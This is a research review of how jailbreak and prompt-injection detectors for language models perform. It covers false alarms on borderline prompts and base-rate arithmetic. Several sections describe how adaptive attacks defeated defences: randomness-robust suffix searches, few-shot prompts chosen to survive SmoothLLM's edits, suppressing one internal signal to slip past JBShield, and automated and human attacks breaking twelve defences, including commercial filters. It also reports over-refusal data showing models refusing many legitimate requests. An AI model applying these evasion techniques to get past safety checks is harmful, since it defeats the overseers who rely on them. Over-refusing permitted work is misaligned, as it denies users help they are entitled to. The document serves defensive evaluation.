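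Earlier messages can also change the probability of refusal. Jordan wrote 60 questions that ask for a negative opinion about a kind of real institution, chosen because Claude Opus 5 sometimes refuses them. When a harmless factual question came first, all nine models tested became less likely to answer, by 4 to 35 percentage points. When a more extreme version of the question came first, which the models usually declined, the effect depended on the model. Opus 5's compliance rate rose from 29% to 66%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 25% to 2%. How close a message is to the refusal boundary can therefore depend on the messages before it.

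### Borderline prompts and current models

XSTest, which Xie and colleagues used to test GradSafe, is the older of the two best-known collections of borderline prompts. Zhang and colleagues, who re-tested Gradient Cuff and GradSafe, quote one of these prompts: "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" *OR-Bench* (2024) presents a much larger collection of about 80,000. Its developers had language models rewrite toxic prompts into harmless ones that still look suspicious. They measured refusals at temperature zero, so their results show how often models refuse but not how consistently.

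Jordan's figures show that recent models have nearly solved XSTest but not the harder collections. A refusal here means a response that two AI judges both classified as a refusal.

| Collection | Kind of prompt | Number | Refused, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Borderline | 250 | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| PHTest | Borderline | 2,027 | 1.5% to 5.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Borderline | 1,319 | 6.2% to 32.8% |
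| FalseReject | Borderline | 1,187 | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| HarmBench | Plain harmful | 191 | 59.7% to 98.4% |
| StrongREJECT | Plain harmful | 313 | 80.8% to 97.8% |

Opus 5 has the lowest figures for OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench, but both are misleading because Anthropic runs a separate classifier in front of the model. That classifier stopped a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 34.6% of the HarmBench prompts. A detector that measures only how the model's own refusals vary would not capture the classifier's decisions.

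Refusal rates are much higher in some specialist fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on questions about biological research, and three of them refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. On identical prompts, the overall refusal rate ranged from 0.6% for models including Llama 3.3 70B to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the legitimate requests but only 52% of those in the next, riskier group. A biologist's questions could therefore lie well inside one model's refusal region, close to the boundary of another's, and far outside a third's.

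Few studies have tested sensitivity detectors on borderline prompts. In the test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, Gradient Cuff flagged 12% of them. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Xunguang Wang et al., 2025) tested several detectors with Llama 3 8B on 1,000 prompts from the full OR-Bench collection, which is easier than OR-Bench-Hard. Its published scores imply a false positive rate of at least 10% for Gradient Cuff and 11% for SmoothLLM. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) reports 12.4% for Gradient Cuff with Vicuna 13B.

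These three results are fairly similar, but the comparison with ordinary prompts differs between tests. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Gradient Cuff's false positive rate was 8.3% in Xunguang Wang and colleagues' test and 13.9% in the *SelfGrader* test. The detector was therefore only slightly worse on borderline prompts than on ordinary ones in one test, and slightly better in the other. Resemblance to a harmful request is evidently not the main cause of its false alarms. Sampling error is a likely cause, and a threshold chosen on one collection of benign prompts may not suit another.

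All of these tests used older open models, and the OR-Bench prompts may have been too easy to show the problem at its worst. A better test would first measure each prompt's refusal probability without a detector, then check whether the detector's false alarms are concentrated on prompts that the model sometimes refuses. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of detectors that use a model's internal activity, keeps OR-Bench separate from prompts that resemble real traffic. That separation would help here too, because the false positive rate for borderline prompts can be much higher than the overall rate.

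### Instability around plain harmful requests

Small random changes that add no meaning can turn a refusal into compliance. Vega, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) on 17 models with 450 harmful requests. They compared each original request with several randomly altered versions, with the model always picking the most likely token. The Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models complied with as much as 11 to 21 percentage points more of the requests, depending on the model. Larger models tended to be safer. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different today.

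Some of these changes crossed the refusal boundary, although they involved no search, no feedback from the model and no pretext. Refusal can therefore be uneven around a plain harmful request before any attacker has optimised it, which counts against the theory that instability is a trace left by an attack program.

Vega and colleagues' result also partly favours detectors. An altered request that avoids refusal this way presumably has many neighbours that the model still refuses, so a sensitivity detector has a good chance of catching it. But harmless prompts whose neighbours draw a similar mix of refusals and answers would cause false positives, and the result gives no reason to expect that mix only around harmful requests.

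*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) notes that models, particularly those without thorough safety training, occasionally answer harmful prompts that contain no jailbreak. Larsen estimated that a user would need two tries to get a compliant answer from the median combination of request and model, counting only combinations that had produced at least one. Many of these combinations probably involved copyright requests, which had by far the highest rate of compliance, so the estimate is weak evidence about more dangerous subjects.

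Plain harmful requests never succeeded in Park and colleagues' tests, but a model that always refuses such requests at temperature zero can still occasionally comply when a user rewords the request or asks again.

### How many flagged prompts would be adversarial

If attacks are rare, most of the prompts Gradient Cuff flags would be benign. On Vicuna, Hu and colleagues measured an average true positive rate of 74.3% and, on easy benign prompts, a false positive rate of 3.4%. If one prompt in 1,000 were adversarial, then out of 100,000 prompts the detector would catch 74 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 3,397 of the 99,900 benign prompts. About 2% of the 3,471 flagged prompts would be adversarial.

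A flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is adversarial by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.743/0.034, or about 22. If one prompt in 1,000 is adversarial, the odds start at 1 to 999 and a flag raises them only to about 22 to 999. If one prompt in 20 is adversarial, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to about 22 to 19, so slightly more than half of the flags are correct.

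Borderline prompts make these figures worse. The table keeps the true positive rate at 74.3% and uses the 12% false positive rate that Zhang and colleagues measured on borderline prompts in a different experiment.

| Benign traffic | False positive rate | Correct flags, 1 in 1,000 adversarial | Correct flags, 1 in 20 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 3.4% | 2.1% | 53% |
| One in ten borderline | 4.3% | 1.7% | 48% |
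| All borderline | 12% | 0.6% | 25% |

A modest share of borderline prompts has little effect on the overall figures, but the detector would flag people who write them, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist researching a poisoning, several times as often as other users.

A developer could send flagged prompts to a person or another system for a closer check instead of refusing them all. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes a monitor that looks for the effects of a jailbreak instead of its wording. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output. If a second check had those rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, it would flag 71 of the 74 attacks in the first example and 34 of the 3,397 benign prompts. About two-thirds of the prompts that both checks flagged would then be adversarial. In practice the mistakes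 would probably overlap, because both systems are more likely to misclassify a borderline prompt.

This arrangement takes a lot of computation because the first check has to run on every prompt, and Gradient Cuff needs up to 110 answers for each one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured an added delay of about 40 seconds per prompt on Llama 3 8B, when the model itself took less than a second. It would make more sense to run a fast classifier first and use the sensitivity test only on prompts that look suspicious. If one in 20 of those were adversarial, the last column of the table would apply. But a classifier that selects prompts by subject would send through mostly borderline ones, so the share of correct flags would probably be closer to 25% than to 53%. That could be good enough for deciding which prompts a human should review.

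The table also treats every prompt as either adversarial or benign, which leaves out plain harmful requests. Stopping one of those is no loss, whatever made the detector flag it. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is adversarial, ten in 1,000 are plain harmful requests, and the detector stops nearly all of those ten. About a quarter of the prompts it stopped would then be harmful, compared with 2% when only jailbreaks are counted. The model would have refused most of the plain harmful requests anyway. The detector would mainly help with the few that the model sometimes answers, and their refusal probability is uncertain enough that a sensitivity test may well catch them.

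## Independent adaptive tests of language-model defences

Most of the detection rates so far for chatbots come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, or from adaptive attacks run by the detector's own developers. In the developers' tests, adaptive attacks did little to help prompts past Gradient Cuff, except for PAIR on Vicuna, and SmoothLLM withstood an adaptive version of GCG. Zhang and colleagues tried to mislead the part of JailGuard that chooses which sentences to edit, and detection accuracy fell by at most 6%. They did not target the comparison of answers that determines whether JailGuard flags a prompt. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector for images also did poorly, and outsiders have more reason than developers to try again when a first attack fails.

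### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published adaptive attacks on 12 defences. They used four kinds of attack. The first used the model's gradients, as GCG does. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. The third kept the most promising prompts and had a language model vary them. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed to defeat the defences by hand. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work, and checked the successful attacks manually.

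| Defence | How it works | Best automated result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | 96% |
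| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a dummy task | Above 80% |
| MELON | Compares an AI agent's actions in two runs | 95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as without the defence. The other figures are attack success rates. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. On a standard test of AI agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

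On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken by humans if anyone in the competition broke it, so the 100% figure doesn't show how often a single skilled person would succeed.

The results also give little indication of how much effort it takes to break a defence. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know only whether each defence could be broken. They consider a defence insecure even if breaking it takes a cluster of processors a day.

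None of the 12 defences measures how refusal changes when the prompt changes, so the results apply to sensitivity detectors only by analogy. The researchers also tested only two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, on requests for harmful content. They tested the other ten on prompt injections placed in third-party text, such as an email.

MELON comes closest to a sensitivity test. It runs an AI agent normally, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the third-party text, and MELON raises an alarm. MELON therefore flags behaviour that stays stable under altered input, whereas Gradient Cuff and SmoothLLM flag instability. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any details of how MELON worked, because some of the injections it found happened to take effect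 only in the first run. When given full details of the defence, it succeeded 95% of the time.

To evade a sensitivity detector, an attacker has to get the same answer from many random copies of a prompt. That could well be harder than getting different behaviour in two predictable runs. The analogy is stronger for how researchers test defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but those rates did not predict how well these defences would hold up against a determined outsider. The same had been true of the image detectors.

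### Two outside attacks on SmoothLLM

A brief literature search found two adaptive tests of SmoothLLM by outside researchers. It found no such tests of Gradient Cuff or JailGuard, although some may exist.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave the attacker full access to the model and the defence. Their attack, a stronger relative of GCG, searched for 20-token suffixes for 50 harmful requests and tested candidates on the complete defended system. Without a defence, Vicuna, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B refused none of the attacked requests. With SmoothLLM, they refused 62%, 64% and 68% respectively, so between 32% and 38% of the attacks avoided a refusal. The earlier adaptive attack by Robey and colleagues had worked no better than ordinary GCG, which succeeded less than 1% of the time.

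One reason for such disagreements is that adaptive attacks are easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues showed this with a filter that rejects improbable text. Their attack on the filtered model succeeded 88% of the time after 100 rounds of search. When the search ignored the filter, success fell to 8%. An easily overlooked mismatch in how the software split the text into tokens reduced it to 9%. A developer who made either mistake could conclude that the defence was robust.

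Chen and colleagues think even the 62% to 68% is too favourable to SmoothLLM. They argue that its randomness interferes with the search, so the program misses attacks that exist. Part of their argument is unconvincing. They point out that 20 extra tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, such as asking why something is dangerous, but answering a harmless request would not be a failure of the defence.

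A test on Llama 2 7B in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives their view better support. This is a different team from the one behind the sharpness detector for text. Their prompts were mostly natural language and contained examples of a chatbot complying with other harmful requests. A search selected combinations of examples that would also work on altered copies of the prompt. It needed the model's output probabilities but not its gradients, and each experiment took at most a couple of hours on one processor.

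The tests used 50 harmful requests, three attempts at each, and three versions of SmoothLLM that altered 20% of the characters. The table shows the share of requests that produced an answer a separate classifier judged harmful. The ranges cover the three versions.

| Examples in the prompt | Random choice, no defence | Random choice, SmoothLLM | Search, no defence | Search, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
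| 2 | 0% | 0% | 58% | 2–10% |
| 4 | 26% | 4–16% | 96% | 56–76% |
| 8 | 38% | 44–70% | 96% | 86–90% |

SmoothLLM stopped most of the attacks that used two examples but few of those that used eight, probably because eight examples are redundant enough for a reader to follow even after a fifth of the characters have changed.

Both outside tests used Llama 2 and the same number of requests, and both counted refusals by searching for keywords. By that count, the suffixes avoided refusal 32% of the time, and the prompts with eight examples did so 94% to 100% of the time. The attacker using the eight-example prompts did far better despite having less access, presumably because they could write a long prompt instead of adding 20 tokens to a fixed request.

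However, counting refusal keywords can greatly overstate an attack's success against SmoothLLM. With two selected examples in the prompt and random character replacement, 90% of requests avoided a refusal, but only 4% produced a harmful answer. Some of the answers that Chen and colleagues counted as non-refusals may also have been harmless.

### When random edits help the attacker

With eight randomly chosen examples, the attack worked more often against SmoothLLM than against the undefended model. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect with a fixed attack that also relies on examples. Vicuna refused 66% of the attack's prompts without a defence, but only 16% and 30% with two defences that randomly change tokens and then have another model repair the text. Vega and colleagues had already shown that random changes can turn refusals of plain harmful requests into compliance.

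SmoothLLM is exposed to this problem because it returns an answer to an altered copy of the prompt. If the model answered the original prompt instead, an attack would have to succeed on both the copy and the original. Its success rate in the example above could then not exceed the undefended model's 38%, apart from chance variation between answers.

### What a mathematical guarantee adds

A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists, so Chen and colleagues also calculated how much change certain defences provably withstand. These defences were detectors of harmful content that average their verdicts over randomly altered copies of a request, not detectors that measure how refusal varies. With Llama 3 as the detector and SmoothLLM's random character replacement, the guarantee covered an average of 3.2 changed characters anywhere in a request. When they left the start of the request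 unaltered and randomised the rest along with some added padding, it covered 5.3. The average GCG suffix in Robey and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 had 95 characters.

If a defence blanks out tokens at random, its guarantee relies on the copies in which every token the attacker changed is blanked out, as RA-LLM's theorem does. When each token is blanked out with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens, the share of such copies is β^d. The guarantee therefore applies only if the detector flags more than 1 − β^d of the randomly blanked copies of the original prompt. With β = 0.1 and three changed tokens, it must flag more than 99.9% of them.

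Even these short distances required a very cautious detector that would reject a prompt if about one in 22,000 of its altered copies looked harmful. At a threshold of one in ten, the guaranteed distance fell to zero for the two token-based defences that the researchers checked. A wide gap therefore remains between the few changed characters that are provably harmless and the long attack prompts that usually succeed.

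### The attacker's cost in text and images

Text can't be changed in tiny steps the way an image can, and a new word can change a model's answer unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable for this reason, and they generally recommend methods that work directly with text. Finding an adversarial prompt should be even harder if the prompt must also still work after random changes.

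The evidence supports this for optimised suffixes. Chen and colleagues compared suffixes made for the undefended Llama 3 with suffixes made for the defended system. The latter lowered the refusal rate from 100% to zero against the filter for improbable text, but only to 82% against a defence that randomly replaces tokens. The adaptive GCG attack on Gradient Cuff, which also had to work across noisy copies, did just as badly. These results show that current programs struggle to find stable suffixes, but they do not show that stable suffixes are rare.

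Testing each candidate on the defended system also takes more computation. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) includes a test against SmoothLLM with six copies, so every defended answer takes six answers from the model. GCG normally tries 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in all. Gradient Cuff needs up to 110 answers per prompt, so running every candidate through it would take up to about 28 million answers. An attacker could avoid most of that by searching on an undefended copy of the model and testing only the best candidates against the defence.

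Attacks that use fluent prompts require far fewer answers. According to Zheng, Pang and colleagues, attacks such as PAIR usually need only tens of queries. Even at 110 answers per attempt, 20 attempts would take 2,200 answers.

Many fluent prompts also seem to be stable under random edits, even though nobody designed them to be. *CCJA* (2025) presents an attack that produces coherent text and reports that SmoothLLM stopped GCG but was less effective against both this attack and AutoDAN. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), SmoothLLM detected only 1.6% of AutoDAN prompts on Mistral 7B, while the undefended model refused 3.2%. On Qwen 2.5 7B it detected 82%, compared with 56% refused without a defence, so stability depends on the model as well as the prompt. The eight randomly chosen examples in Zheng, Pang and colleagues' experiment also worked on altered copies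 at least as often as on the original.

The difficulty of searching over text therefore protects a model mainly against suffixes. It protects it much less against people, who can write a new pretext without searching over tokens and, unlike someone altering an image, don't have to keep the change small.

### Signals from inside the model

Researchers have also run adaptive tests on detectors that read a model's internal activity. JBShield looks for one pattern associated with harmful content and another associated with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are present. Its developers reported that adaptive GCG attacks never succeeded on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) gave an attacker full access to the model and detector and up to 600 rounds of search per request. In their main experiments, the best attack evaded detection and produced harmful output for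 53.4% of the suffixes it generated, corresponding to about 47 of 100 requests. It took only 40 rounds on average. The attack suppressed the harmful-content pattern and left the jailbreak pattern in place, which was enough because JBShield requires both.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, RTV, which measures how closely the model's internal activity on a prompt aligns with its usual direction for refusal. It measures this at three layers for each of the last five tokens and flags prompts whose 15 readings resemble neither those of ordinary harmless prompts nor those of plain harmful requests. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of the ordinary harmless prompts, RTV caught all 164 attacks made for JBShield. Their best attack on RTV itself succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many rounds as the attack on JBShield.

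Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's two goals, since suppressing refusal pushes the readings away from those of a harmless prompt. Yu and colleagues made a similar argument for their two tests on images, but a different kind of search later found images that passed both. No such result is known for RTV, but Derya and Sunar did not test changing embeddings directly, which defeated related detectors in earlier work they cite. An attacker may not need that method, since RTV missed 42% of PAIR prompts and 28% of AutoDAN prompts even without adaptation.

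SALO, a detector developed by Hu, Wang and colleagues, relies on the fact that a model processes a request before any suffix added to it, so the suffix cannot change the internal activity the request has already produced. A small network trained on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts checks the whole prompt for signs of refusal. At a 10% false positive rate on XSTest, SALO caught 85% to 97% of GCG attacks and at least 98.8% of AutoDAN attacks on three models.

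The suffix can still affect SALO's output because the network also processes that part of the prompt. In an adaptive test on 70 requests, the detection rate fell from 98.6% to 84.3%. Only one prompt both escaped detection and produced the requested content, a review of a product the writer had never used. Most of the prompts that escaped detection had become too garbled for the model to follow.

However, this attack was weak. It ran for 50 rounds, a tenth of GCG's usual number, and gave heavy weight to evading the detector. Even with no attempt at evasion, the same short search obtained harmful answers to only 26% of the requests. Hu, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that SALO can miss encoded requests if the model doesn't recognise them as harmful.

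Internal signals have a practical advantage over Gradient Cuff, since RTV needs one pass through the model instead of up to 110 answers. It is much less clear whether they are harder to evade. JBShield reported an attack success rate of zero, but an outside attack later succeeded against it, and the low attack success rates for RTV and SALO come from their own developers.

### Safeguards in commercial use

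The filters that Nasr and colleagues tested include Google's commercial product Model Armor and Meta's openly available PromptGuard. PromptGuard is a small language model trained on benign prompts and known attacks, so it classifies text and does not measure how refusal varies. Google does not publish enough about Model Armor to determine whether the same is true of it. Anthropic also places separate classifiers in front of some of its models, as Jordan's tests of Opus 5 showed.

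These examples show that companies deploy detectors that adaptive attackers can defeat, but not whether any company uses a sensitivity test in a public service. The automated search got past both Model Armor and PromptGuard more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider such filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. However, the team's attacks also succeeded against several filters used together.
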